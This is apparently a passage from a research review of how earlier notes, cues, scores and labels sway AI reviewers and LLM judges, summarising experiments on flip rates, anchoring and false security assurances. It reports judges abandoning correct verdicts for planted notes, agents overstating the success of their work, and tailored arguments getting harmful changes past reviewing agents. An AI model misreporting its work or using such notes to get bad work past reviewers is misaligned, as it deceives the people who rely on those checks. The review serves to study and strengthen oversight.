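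The pilot's biggest gap is that it had no verifier that worked without the worker's reasoning. Such a verifier could have received only the claim, or reviewed the item from scratch before comparing its result with the worker's. Without one for comparison, the effect of reading the reasoning can't be separated from a model's tendency to agree with itself. In the October paper, Song no longer relies on the pilot's conclusion.

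The March paper contrasts the pilot with its own main analysis, in which three agents each examined a different group of benchmark problems and were not supposed to see one another's conclusions. One agent cross-checked a problem from another's group and classified it differently, which Song attributes to the separation. But the agents were Claude Code sessions that saved their state in Markdown files, and the paper describes nothing that would have stopped one session from opening another's files. The agents may not have seen one another's conclusions, but the only evidence for this is the rule against it.

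### Reports from practitioners

Two field reports add observations from working systems. They are weak evidence, since each describes a single organization's own system without a controlled comparison.

*Contaminated by Design*, a post on the blog of the security company Contrast Security, describes a test with a deliberately vulnerable program. Three reviewing agents independently flagged the vulnerability as critical. A coordinating agent then assessed their findings and overrode all three, so nobody fixed the program. The company read the coordinator's reasoning and found that it had inferred from the name of its working folder, "vulnfactory", that the vulnerability was intentional. After the company renamed the folder "work", the problem did not recur, though the post doesn't give the number of later runs.

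A folder name misled the coordinator, which went against the three prior conclusions in front of it, all of them correct and in agreement. This case is, if anything, a counterexample to the idea that a reviewing agent simply adopts the verdicts it reads. But it does show that an agent can give great weight to text that nobody meant as information, and that the final result doesn't reveal this. Contrast Security says it might have blamed the failure on an unreliable model if it had not read the reasoning.

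The other report, *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), comes from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that uses about a dozen AI agents. Each agent loaded a file of its own notes at the start of every session. One agent confidently repeated an outdated line from its notes three times, and each time only a check of the original source corrected it. The agents were continuing their own work, not reviewing another agent's, so the episode is weak evidence of how a reviewer would treat another agent's notes.

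When the company tried to clean up, it first searched for such files in the usual folders and missed the largest one, a 122-kilobyte file in an unusual place. It also emptied one agent's notes file, then found that a second file, which the agent also loaded at every start, had grown into a log of 144 past sessions. A team that tries to move prior conclusions out of a reviewer's reach could easily miss files in the same way.

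### How the exposure came to light

The verdict alone did not reveal the exposure in any of these cases. Dong identified the leak from the list of files in the prompt, an outside audit found the answer key in the CrossAudit repository, and Contrast Security had to read the agent's reasoning. Song had no record to consult, so whether the review had been exposed remained unknown. Several of these researchers were unusually careful. They registered their plans in advance, had a second company's model check their work, and published the results of those checks, but they still missed the exposure at first. Less careful projects probably miss more, but the published cases can't confirm this because they come only from people who looked and reported what they found.

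For the same reason, the cases don't provide a value for *e*, the share of reviews with exposure, or for *f*, the share of correct rejections that exposure turns into approvals. Measuring *f* would require the same reviewer to judge the same work with and without the prior conclusion. Of these cases, the closest to this is Dong's repeated rating, in which one of the two raters already knew the earlier labels.

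## Experiments with reviewers that can inspect the work themselves

Brown and colleagues measured how a false note changes the verdicts of reviewers that can query databases, open files and run tests. Such a reviewer doesn't depend on anyone's account of the work, so it can often discover that a note is false.

A reviewer of this kind is usually called an *agent-as-a-judge*. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as one that builds its verdict by carrying out explicit checks and using the results. Its examples include probing the workspace, handing part of the check to another agent, and retrieving a stored evaluation, so such a reviewer may look up an earlier verdict as an ordinary part of its work.

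### One false sentence in the prompt

Brown and colleagues used about 980 records of finished agent runs from five datasets. Three come from AJ-Bench, a benchmark for agentic judges, and cover changes to Postgres databases, file management, and research on the open web. The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified, which supplies about half of the runs. Each dataset has a deterministic checker, such as a set of hidden tests, that establishes whether a run succeeded without relying on a model's judgment.

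The four judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge received the full record of a run and tools for inspecting the result, and had to investigate before answering whether the agent had completed the task. It judged each run three times without a cue, and its majority answer counted as its verdict.

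The judge then evaluated the run three more times, with a sentence added to its system prompt about a made-up expert review that contradicted its first verdict. If it had passed the run, it read that a domain expert had already looked at the run and was confident that the agent had not met every requirement. If it had failed the run, it read that the expert had found all requirements met.

The main result is the *harmful flip rate*, which is the share of a judge's correct verdicts without the cue that become wrong when the cue is added. In one run, an agent correctly added 200 customer records to a database. Without a cue, the judge counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers, looked up several customers and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With a cue, it made much the same checks and wrote that the database evidence was clear. It then tried to reconcile this evidence with the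 expert's claim, wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and marked the run as failed with a confidence of 0.7.

If at least two of the three reviews in each condition went this way, the run counts as a harmful flip, because the verdict was right without the cue and wrong with it. The harmful flip rate is the share of runs judged correctly without the cue that were judged incorrectly with it. Opus 4.7 judged 61 of the 82 Postgres runs correctly without a cue. With the cue, it got 29 of those 61 wrong, a harmful flip rate of 48%.

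### How often the verdict changed

The table shows the harmful flips among the verdicts that each judge had got right. The totals are sums over the five datasets.

| Dataset | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgres | 29 of 61 (48%) | 15 of 57 (26%) | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 46 (48%) |
| File management | 43 of 107 (40%) | 10 of 97 (10%) | 43 of 76 (57%) | 25 of 86 (29%) |
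| Web research | 41 of 113 (36%) | 30 of 110 (27%) | 15 of 107 (14%) | 7 of 109 (6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 of 71 (39%) | 13 of 74 (18%) | 28 of 85 (33%) | 13 of 93 (14%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 of 395 (37%) | 10 of 393 (3%) | 47 of 392 (12%) | 129 of 357 (36%) |
| Total | 287 of 747 (38%) | 78 of 731 (11%) | 169 of 707 (24%) | 196 of 691 (28%) |

The abstract's figure of "up to 40%" roughly matches the total for Opus 4.7. Some individual cells are much higher, but they are based on few runs.

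Without a cue, the four judges were about equally accurate, between 70.5% and 76.3%, and Opus 4.7 was the best of them. If the false note appears wherever it can spoil a correct verdict, and nowhere else, Opus 4.7 falls to 47.0% and becomes the worst. Sonnet 4.6 falls only from 74.7% to 66.8%. A team that chose its reviewer by accuracy on clean tasks could thus end up with the one that notes influence most. (Sonnet 4.6 had itself produced the runs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and Brown and colleagues suspect that a preference for its own work made it harder to sway there.)

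Some of these flips probably happened by chance, because a judge's answers vary from one review to the next and the harmful flip rate counts only verdicts that were correct the first time. Suppose a judge passes a good run 70% of the time. The majority of three reviews is then right 78% of the time, so three more reviews without any cue would reverse a correct verdict in 22% of such cases. The design has no second round of uncued reviews, which would have shown how often this happens. Chance can't matter much for Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, at least, because only 3% of its correct verdicts were reversed for any reason.

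Brown and colleagues also tried a weaker cue, whose writer claims no authority, admits "I only skimmed this quickly", and suspects that the agent might not have finished. This remark reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average across judges and datasets, or 8% of all correct verdicts pooled, compared with 31% and 26% for the expert's note. Chance is a bigger concern here than for the expert's note, so although the offhand remark seems to have some effect, it may well be smaller than 8%.

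Longer investigation did not reliably keep the judges from flipping. The two Claude judges flipped more often in longer reviews (the correlation between the number of turns and flipping was 0.21 for Opus 4.7 and 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6), while the open-weight judges flipped less often (−0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B and −0.12 for Qwen3-235B). Brown and colleagues conclude that prompting a Claude judge to look harder would not fix the problem. The data don't establish this, because the judges chose how long to investigate. Difficult runs take longer to review and are probably also easier to misjudge. A judge whose evidence contradicts the note may also spend extra turns trying to explain the contradiction, as in the database example.

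### What makes a note persuasive

To find out which features of the cue matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a different task. The model received failed runs and a list of seven or nine error types, and had to mark the types that each run showed. The cue claimed that the run showed all of them. The cue's effect was measured as the share of types left unmarked without the cue that the model marked with it. For example, if the model marked two of seven types without the cue, and those two plus two more with it, the effect would be 2 in 5, or 40%.

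| Feature | Effect of each version |
|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the errors are present: 65%; tells the judge to treat the run as having them: 46%; asks it to check for them: 22% to 24%, depending on the grammar |
| Named source | Domain expert: 80%; "reviewer": 69%; nobody: 62%; automated checker: 54%; earlier LLM judge: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62%; "likely": 41%; "appearing to": 35%; "possibly": 22% |
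| Position | System prompt: 77%; user message after the record: 66%; one agent message at the end of the record: 43%; five agent messages within the record: 34%; twenty-five: 42% |

A request to check had about a third of the effect of a plain claim, even though both named the same expert and the same errors. This suggests that a generator will do less damage if it writes "check whether this works with several servers" in its handover notes than if it writes "this works with several servers".

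These figures measure how far a cue moves the judge but not how often it misleads the judge, because all of the runs had actually failed and no checker established which types of error were present. Some of the added marks may therefore have been right. All of the cues were also accusations of error rather than claims of success. Brown and colleagues tested these features with only one judge, the one that had changed its verdicts least on the pass/fail question.

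The ranking of sources is partly sensible, because a reader should trust an expert more than an earlier language model. If the judge is right 75% of the time, the expert is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then the expert is right in 86% of their disagreements. A judge that knew its own error rate would often have good reason to defer, so the harmful flip rate counts some reasonable trust as failure. The judge had no such reason in the database migration, where it had counted the 200 rows itself and could not name any requirement that the agent had missed.

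### How the judges arrived at the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types. In one type, *over-trust*, the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then changes its verdict to match the cue, as in the migration. Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful flips by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harmful flips by the two open-weight judges were spread more widely across the three types.

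In *hallucination*, the judge invents a fact or a requirement that justifies the cue. One agent had to sort nine files into three folders by size. The judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place. It then decided that the agent had sorted a backup copy and that the official checker probably looked somewhere else. But the judge's own commands had shown that the "backup" was the folder under evaluation.

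In *under-investigation*, the judge stops at the first sign that the cue is right. One agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees, but instead invented a table with 12 rows and analyzed that. Without a cue, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. Given a note that an expert had found the work complete, the judge looked only at the small table and rated the work 95% complete. It noticed that the agent seemed to have made up the data, but called this a minor concern. It made 11 tool calls, compared with 30 without the cue. This is the published example closest to a reviewer that reads "all tests pass" and then does only a shallow check.

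A panel of three language models assigned the types by comparing each flipped review with an uncued review of the same run. The classification also covers questions other than pass or fail, such as how complete the work was. These questions had no official checker, so the panel's own opinion was used instead. Brown and colleagues therefore had three people classify 97 flips on the pass/fail question without seeing the panel's labels. By majority, the people labelled 73% of them over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The panel had labelled 26 of the same 97 flips as hallucination, compared with 9 by the people, so it overestimated how often judges invent things.

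The types also differ in how easy they are to detect. In cases of over-trust, the judge's reasoning still contains the correct conclusion, so a careful reader can see that the verdict contradicts it. An under-investigated review lacks the decisive check, so its reasoning and verdict may look consistent.

### Four countermeasures

Brown and colleagues tried four ways of making Sonnet 4.6 more resistant:

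- A *guard instruction* adds one line to the prompt. It warns that any earlier review or stated outcome may be unreliable and tells the judge to reach its own conclusion.
- A *cite-evidence checklist* makes the judge derive the requirements itself and cite an observed artifact for each one.
- A *learned skill* is a page of advice on grounding verdicts in evidence, which the researchers distilled from the judge's past runs.
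- A *sufficiency gate* is a second pass without tools that overturns a "fail" verdict if the verdict cites no specific failure.

They also measured the *helpful flip rate*: of the verdicts that the judge gets wrong without the cue, the share that the cue corrects.

| Countermeasure | Harmful flips, before → after | Helpful flips, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Guard instruction | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
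| Cite-evidence checklist | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
| Learned skill | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| Sufficiency gate | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

(The starting rate of 18% is higher than the 11% that follows from the judge's flip counts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The guard instruction adds almost no overhead and prevented most of the harmful flips. But Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of cue the judge would face, and they warn that a more general instruction would probably do worse. The sufficiency gate can't help against a note that claims success, because it checks only "fail" verdicts.

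### Calibration or blinding

Brown and colleagues don't want to hide prior conclusions from the judge, mainly because that would lose the helpful flips. They call for "calibration, not censorship". A calibrated judge would read the prior conclusion but give it credit only when its own investigation confirms it.

In one of their cases, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favorites, but the web page with the list was blocked. Without a cue, the judge assumed that the claim was plausible and passed the run. A note that the work was incomplete prompted the judge to look for evidence, though the note itself contained none. The judge found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film was not on the list, and failed the run.

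Better investigation of this kind produced 33% of the helpful flips. In another 29%, the judge just adopted the cue, which happened to be right, and in the remaining 38% it reinterpreted evidence it already had. Most of the helpful flips that blinding would prevent therefore involved no new evidence.

Overall accuracy doesn't favor exposure either. When the cue contradicted every verdict, right or wrong, Sonnet 4.6 ended at 75.1%, practically the same as without a cue, and the other three judges lost between 4 and 14 percentage points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to calibration, though, because a cue that always contradicts the judge is right only when the judge is wrong. That happened about a quarter of the time, and real notes are probably right more often.

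A rough calculation shows the effect of a note that always claims success. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 fixes, 200 of them wrong, and a blinded reviewer judges 75% of both the good and the bad ones correctly. It rejects 150 bad fixes, approves the other 50, and wrongly rejects 200 good ones. Suppose every fix then comes with a note saying it works, and the reviewer reverses 18% of its correct rejections and 30% of its wrong ones, which are Sonnet's rates. The note turns 27 correct rejections and 60 wrong ones into approvals. The reviewer is now right 783 times instead of 750, but it approves 77 bad fixes instead of 50. Showing the note is worthwhile only if wrongly rejecting a good fix does at least 45% as much harm as approving a bad one, which is usually not the case in software that handles payments.

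Nobody has yet built the calibrated judge that Brown and colleagues describe, and none of their four countermeasures achieves it. A stricter approach is to let a program decide whether the judge's evidence is good enough. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested this on two small models without tools. A reviewer saw another model's proposal for a policy problem and could recommend a replacement. When every recommendation took effect, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Ali then allowed a replacement only if the reviewer supplied a record of a rule violation and a valid repair, which a program checked against the task data. All 96 correct proposals then stayed in place, and the reviewers still repaired as many rule-breaking proposals as before.

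The gate makes results worse when a proposal breaks no rule but could be better. On a second set of problems, about choosing public projects, it lowered the share of such proposals that ended up optimal by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other. Ali's reviewers also overruled the earlier model too readily, which is the opposite of the fault in Brown's. But a similar gate could apply to changes of verdict, so that a reviewer could switch to approving a fix after reading a note only if it supplied a new test result.

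### From a planted cue to a note found by search

Brown and colleagues never placed the cue in a file the judge could find, or in the output of a tool, where the text of NOTES.md would appear, so their experiments give no value for *e*. The nearest case is a message by the agent within the record under review, which had about half the effect of a cue in the system prompt. A found note would also come from a weaker source, since a cue from an earlier language model moved the judge about half as much as one from a domain expert. Both differences suggest that a found note does less harm than the expert's sentence, but how they combine is unknown.

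The direction of a cue also matters, because *f* counts only rejections that turn into approvals. Generators mostly err by being too optimistic. In their study of work reports, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. In Brown's experiment, cues that asserted success did less harm than cues that asserted failure on four of the five datasets. On Postgres, success cues reversed 34% of correct verdicts and failure cues reversed 61%. The corresponding rates were 18% and 50% on file management, 14% and 53% on web research, and 5% and 28% on Terminal-Bench.

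On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, cues that asserted success reversed more correct verdicts (36%) than cues that asserted failure (21%). This dataset is the most like the double-payment example, because its agents fix bugs in existing software. Brown and colleagues guess that the result arose because the judges may have seen the benchmark in training, or because the records contain passing tests that the agents had already run. The second guess would also apply to the double-payment fix, since the reviewer would see tests that really do pass and a note that agrees with them.

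Over all five datasets, the cue that asserted success turned 12% of correct rejections into approvals for Sonnet 4.6, 13% for GPT-OSS-120B, 25% for Opus 4.7 and 28% for Qwen3-235B. These are better values for *f* than the 40% used earlier, which combines changes in both directions. If a blinded reviewer misses 30% of errors and the generator errs in 20% of cases, full exposure at these rates would raise undetected errors from 6.0% of all cases to between 7.7% and 9.9%. This range may be too high for an ordinary notes file.

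Experiments with the generator's own claims point to a smaller effect. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) randomly added the agent's final message to its code change for 2,100 combinations of agent and software bug. As a placebo, some prompts contained the same agent's message about a different bug. The message did not make any of the three judges accept more failed fixes, and the largest estimated increase was 0.4 percentage points. These judges seem to have worked from the prompt alone, so they had less to go on than Brown's. (Other experiments show judges without tools an earlier score, as in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026).)

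*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a reviewer that did have tools. The reviewer started with a fresh context, received the task and the agent's changes, and could run its own checks in the agent's workspace. The agent then revised its work using the reviewer's findings. In some versions the reviewer based its checks on the task alone, and in others it also used the agent's claims. Some versions also gave it the full record of the agent's run.

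All four combinations helped, and the agent's claims made little difference. On Terminal-Bench, reviews guided by the task alone raised the share of solved tasks by 6.9 percentage points without the record and 9.5 with it. Adding the claims lowered these gains to 5.9 and 8.4. On SWE-bench Verified, the claims lowered the gain from 6.6 to 5.1 points without the record but raised it from 3.9 to 6.1 with it. These are averages over seven coding models on small subsets of tasks, so differences of one or two points may be noise. The experiment also measured the final work, not the critic's verdicts, so it could miss cases where a claim led the critic to approve bad work if testing other claims helped it catch as many errors.

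The arguments in a note may matter more than its claim of success. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, found that plain assurances in a pull request almost never got harmful changes past reviewing agents, whereas detailed arguments tailored to the change usually did. They studied deliberate deception, but a generator that is honestly mistaken about its fix also gives specific reasons. For example, "The code now looks for an earlier payment first" is true, relevant and easy to confirm, but it draws the reviewer's attention away from whether the fix works with several servers. Brown's one-sentence cue contains no such argument, so in this respect it may understate the effect of a real note.

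Reviewers may handle an earlier agent's claims much better when their task is to check those claims. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 419 work reports along with the records of the work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It reached a macro-F1 score (the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) of 93% when given guidance on the usual types of false claim, and scored about 13 points lower when given only a one-line request. The experiment tested whether the model could tell if a report matches the record, which is easier than checking whether the code is right.

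How much this matters also depends on how good the reviewer is without a note. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models each review 2,180 finished pieces of code by coding agents, half of which were wrong. The reviewers didn't know who had written the code, and on average they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven models, including all four from Anthropic, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three from OpenAI were stricter, but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. The errors were hard to catch, since the agents that made them had submitted the work as finished.

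A reviewer that misses most errors has few correct rejections to lose. If it misses 85% of errors on its own, constant exposure with an *f* of 20% raises its miss rate only to 88%. For a reviewer that misses 30%, the same exposure raises the miss rate to 44%. Keeping notes away from the reviewer therefore helps most when the reviewer is good. A poor reviewer would benefit far more from better tests than from not seeing the notes.

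## Experiments that put an earlier score or verdict in the prompt

Most experiments on anchoring in AI judges give the judge no tools. Researchers write an earlier score or verdict into the prompt, next to the work, so the judge is certain to be exposed to it but can't run anything to check whether it was right. But these experiments are easy to repeat thousands of times, so researchers can change one sentence at a time and measure how much verdicts vary by chance.

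Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked six models to choose the better of two answers, then asked again with an added sentence saying that 90% of people believed one of them was better. The models kept their choice in 61% to 79% of cases, compared with 86% to 93% when asked again without the sentence, so chance explains less than half of the changes for every model. Changing the percentage in the sentence made little difference.

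### A low score attached to a revised answer

A numerical score is closer to what one reviewer might leave for the next. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be competent but not exceptional, with five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual answers.

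The researchers gave each judge every text in three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the answer and the grading criteria. The second added that the answer was a revision. The third also gave the number of the attempt and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The score was therefore unrelated to the text's quality, but the researchers didn't tell the judges this. They ran every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is) and got 185,271 valid judgments.

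The table compares the third version with the first.

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
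| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though for two of them the change was tiny. A small shift in scores can change the pass rate a lot when many texts are close to the pass mark. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lowered its scores by 0.7 points on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

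The effect was weakest on code review, where scores fell by 0.047 points on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. At the lowest temperature, the interval for code review included zero. A judge may have firmer evidence of its own when it reads code, but five texts are too few to establish that, and the models differed a lot.

The prior score was always below the pass mark because the researchers assumed a workflow where only rejected work is reviewed again. The experiment therefore can't show whether a high prior score, such as 4.8, would raise the new score. That case is more worrying if the note comes from a generator that has rated its own fix as successful. A low prior score can also be informative in this workflow, since a revision of a failed answer is probably worse than average. Some of the shift in the new score may therefore be justified.

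### Does the size of the score matter?

Anchoring usually means that a higher anchor leads to a higher estimate. Kapetanovic and colleagues start from the classic experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 answered 25%, and those who saw 65 answered 45%.

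To find out whether AI judges respond in the same way, the researchers looked at token probabilities. Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible token. GPT-4.1's interface shows these probabilities, so the researchers could see how likely the model was to begin its score with a 3, a 4 or a 5. They used one creative-writing text on which the effect was large, with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

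Without a prior score, the first digit was 5 with 93% probability and 4 with 7% probability. With a prior score, it was 4 practically every time, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The researchers call this response *threshold-like* because the judge reacts to the presence of the metadata but hardly to the value of the score. Llama-3.2-3B partly repeated the pattern, and the two larger Llama models showed no clear shift.

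The experiment can't rule out the simple explanation that the judge took in only that the work had failed before. All four prior scores were failing grades, so such a judge would respond to all of them in the same way. Including some passing grades would have tested this. The probe also ignored everything after the first digit, although GPT-4.1's scores averaged 4.36 and so must have included decimals.

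The pattern isn't consistent even for GPT-4.1. In another test, on a single summary, scores dropped overall but still showed ordinary anchoring, with each additional point in the prior score raising the new score by about 0.27 points.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested categories instead of scores, using 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had classified each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged every message with and without a prior label.

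For the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong, the prior label was the classifier's actual mistake. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these (21.62%) when it didn't see the label and 25 (11.26%) when it did. Telling it only that this was a second attempt did not lower the correction rate (22.97%). For the other 219 messages, the researchers made up a wrong label. GPT-4.1 labelled 167 of these correctly when it didn't see the made-up label, and switched to that label on 17 of the 167 (10.18%) when it did.

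The first result is this experiment's closest match to a reviewer reading a mistaken verdict. The share of correct objections that disappear with exposure, *f*, is at least 48% for the classifier's real mistakes and about 10% for the made-up ones. Real mistakes may be more persuasive because they are plausible, whereas a random label is often obviously wrong. The messages in the first group were also harder, so GPT-4.1's correct answers may have been less stable to begin with. Either way, experiments with randomly chosen wrong verdicts could understate the harm from a real note, since generators make mistakes where the work is hard.

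GPT-4.1 wasn't a good second opinion even when it didn't see the classifier's label. It made the same mistake as the classifier in 66% of the 222 cases, and this rose to 82% when the label was in the prompt.

### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

The researchers tried two changes to the prompt. One required the judge to analyze each criterion separately before deciding. The other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They tested both changes with GPT-4.1, on the single summary and on the messages. Each cell in the table shows the result without the prior score or label, then an arrow, then the result with it.

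| Prompt | Mean score for one summary | Correct labels (219 messages) | Mistakes corrected (222 messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 → 3.82 | 76.3% → 68.5% | 21.6% → 11.3% |
| Step by step | 4.46 → 3.83 | 68.0% → 62.6% | 36.9% → 22.5% |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 74.4% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 22.5% |

Neither change reduced the drop on the summary. Step-by-step reasoning increased it from 0.43 to 0.63 points, and the warning left it about the same (0.46). The warning did stop the judge from following the specific value of the prior score, so a researcher who measured only that effect would have concluded that the warning worked.

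The warning did help on the 219 messages. Accuracy no longer fell, and the share of correct answers that switched to the made-up label dropped from 10.2% to 4.3%. With step-by-step reasoning this share was 13.4%, but the numbers are too small to tell whether that is worse than the plain prompt.

Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer of the classifier's real mistakes when it saw the classifier's labels than when it didn't. But it still corrected slightly more than it did with the plain prompt and no labels, so a better prompt can make up for the loss from exposure. It is unclear why the warning worked on one task and not the other, and one summary and one model provide little evidence. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant metadata where the workflow allows it.

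### Less willing to flag, or worse at telling good code from bad

A cue can also improve a judge's results. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had models choose the better of two pieces of code and added cues to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority. Several cues raised accuracy when they favored the right code and lowered it when they favored the wrong code. So accuracy alone doesn't show how a cue affects a judge.

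For reviewers that flag faulty code, two kinds of change are possible. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 bad and 100 good pieces of code, first without a note and then with a note that says the code is fine (invented numbers):

| | Bad code flagged | Good code flagged | Difference | Correct verdicts (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a note | 70 | 30 | 40 | 140 |
| With a note: less willing to flag | 50 | 10 | 40 | 140 |
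| With a note: worse at telling them apart | 50 | 30 | 20 | 120 |

In both cases, the reviewer makes 20 fewer detections with the note. If the reviewer has only become less willing to flag code, it also raises 20 fewer false alarms and still tells good code from bad as well as before. If it has become worse at telling them apart, its false alarms don't fall. An experiment that includes only bad code can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure false alarms.

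The first kind of change can still be dangerous. When most fixes are correct, a more lenient reviewer can approve more wrong ones while its overall accuracy rises, as in the calculation with Sonnet's flip rates in the previous section. A team that tracked only accuracy would think the notes were helping.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the shares of vulnerable and harmless functions that models flagged as vulnerable. They used 435 C and C++ functions with a known security flaw, each paired with a harmless counterpart, from the public dataset PrimeVul. Eight models judged every function, with no prior result or after a sentence saying that an automated security analysis had marked it SAFE or VULNERABLE. The table gives both shares for five of the models, in the form vulnerable functions flagged / harmless functions flagged.

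| Model | No label | "SAFE" | "VULNERABLE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 52% / 49% | 28% / 23% | 69% / 68% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39% / 38% | 21% / 20% | 49% / 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% / 28% | 20% / 18% | 46% / 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 63% | 61% / 51% | 89% / 84% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90% / 86% | 90% / 89% | 81% / 78% |

Labeling code "SAFE" cut detections by nearly half for Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 Coder, and by 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT 5.2 ignored the "SAFE" label but flagged less code when told that the code was vulnerable. Mistral Small 3 also went against the label, and the researchers don't know why.

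Some prompts instead said that the code had "passed the pre-merge security checks", a softer statement that is closer to "all tests pass". This usually had less effect than the label "SAFE". Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3% of its detections and Qwen3 Coder 12%, but Llama 3.3 still lost 45%. For most models, saying that the code had *not* passed had as much effect as the label "VULNERABLE".

Detections and false alarms rose or fell together in nearly every case. Shahriar and colleagues also varied the description of the code's author and the wording of the task. Across all 48 combinations on this dataset, each percentage point of change in detections came with 0.994 points of change in false alarms. They compare the effect to a volume knob because these changes make a model more or less ready to say "vulnerable" without making it better at finding flaws. GPT 5.2 newly flagged nine vulnerable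 functions when told that a famous security engineer had written them, but it correctly identified the flaw in only two.

But these models could barely tell vulnerable code from harmless code. Without a label, Llama 3.3 flagged 52% of the vulnerable code and 49% of the harmless code. If a model can't distinguish two functions, any cue will move its verdicts on both by about the same amount. That equal shift is thus a good description of weak reviewers, but the experiment doesn't establish that a competent reviewer could still tell the two kinds of code apart after reading a note. The models also had to explain themselves in ten words or fewer, which left little room for analysis.

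### Claims that the reviewer could check

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested specific claims that a reviewer could verify, unlike a bare label such as "SAFE". Liu and Gao wrote a program that lists which safety checks protect each risky operation in a function and which are missing. They then gave models true and falsified notes about the same operations. One false note included the claim that a value "is checked before this access (line 12)", although line 12 contained only a return statement. The study covers 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from PrimeVul, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

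False assurances that a missing check was present made models overlook real flaws. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. The researchers later tested seven models, four of which lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. The average effect may be smaller, since the chat model lost 8 points when Liu and Gao pooled all their samples.

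False alarms, which claimed that an existing check was missing, never significantly lowered accuracy. They helped the chat model, which correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions when given false alarms and 67% when given true notes. When told that a check was missing, the model looked for it and found it. Its answers disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

If notes only changed a model's willingness to flag, false assurances and false alarms should be about equally persuasive. Liu and Gao test this by subtracting one effect from the other:

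asymmetry = (increase in "safe" verdicts due to false assurances) − (increase in "vulnerable" verdicts due to false alarms)

Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 percentage points over the seven later models, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6 points. The average asymmetry between the two effects was 16 points after rounding, with a 95% interval from 10 to 24. Liu and Gao had specified this test before running any of the seven models.

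Specific notes can therefore do the second kind of damage in the worked table. With true notes, the chat model flagged 75% of the vulnerable functions and about 33% of the fixed ones. If an analysis tool makes its mistakes only on vulnerable functions, the first figure falls to 64% and the second stays where it is, so the difference shrinks from 42 points to 31. (This is a rough comparison, because the two figures come from partly different pairs.)

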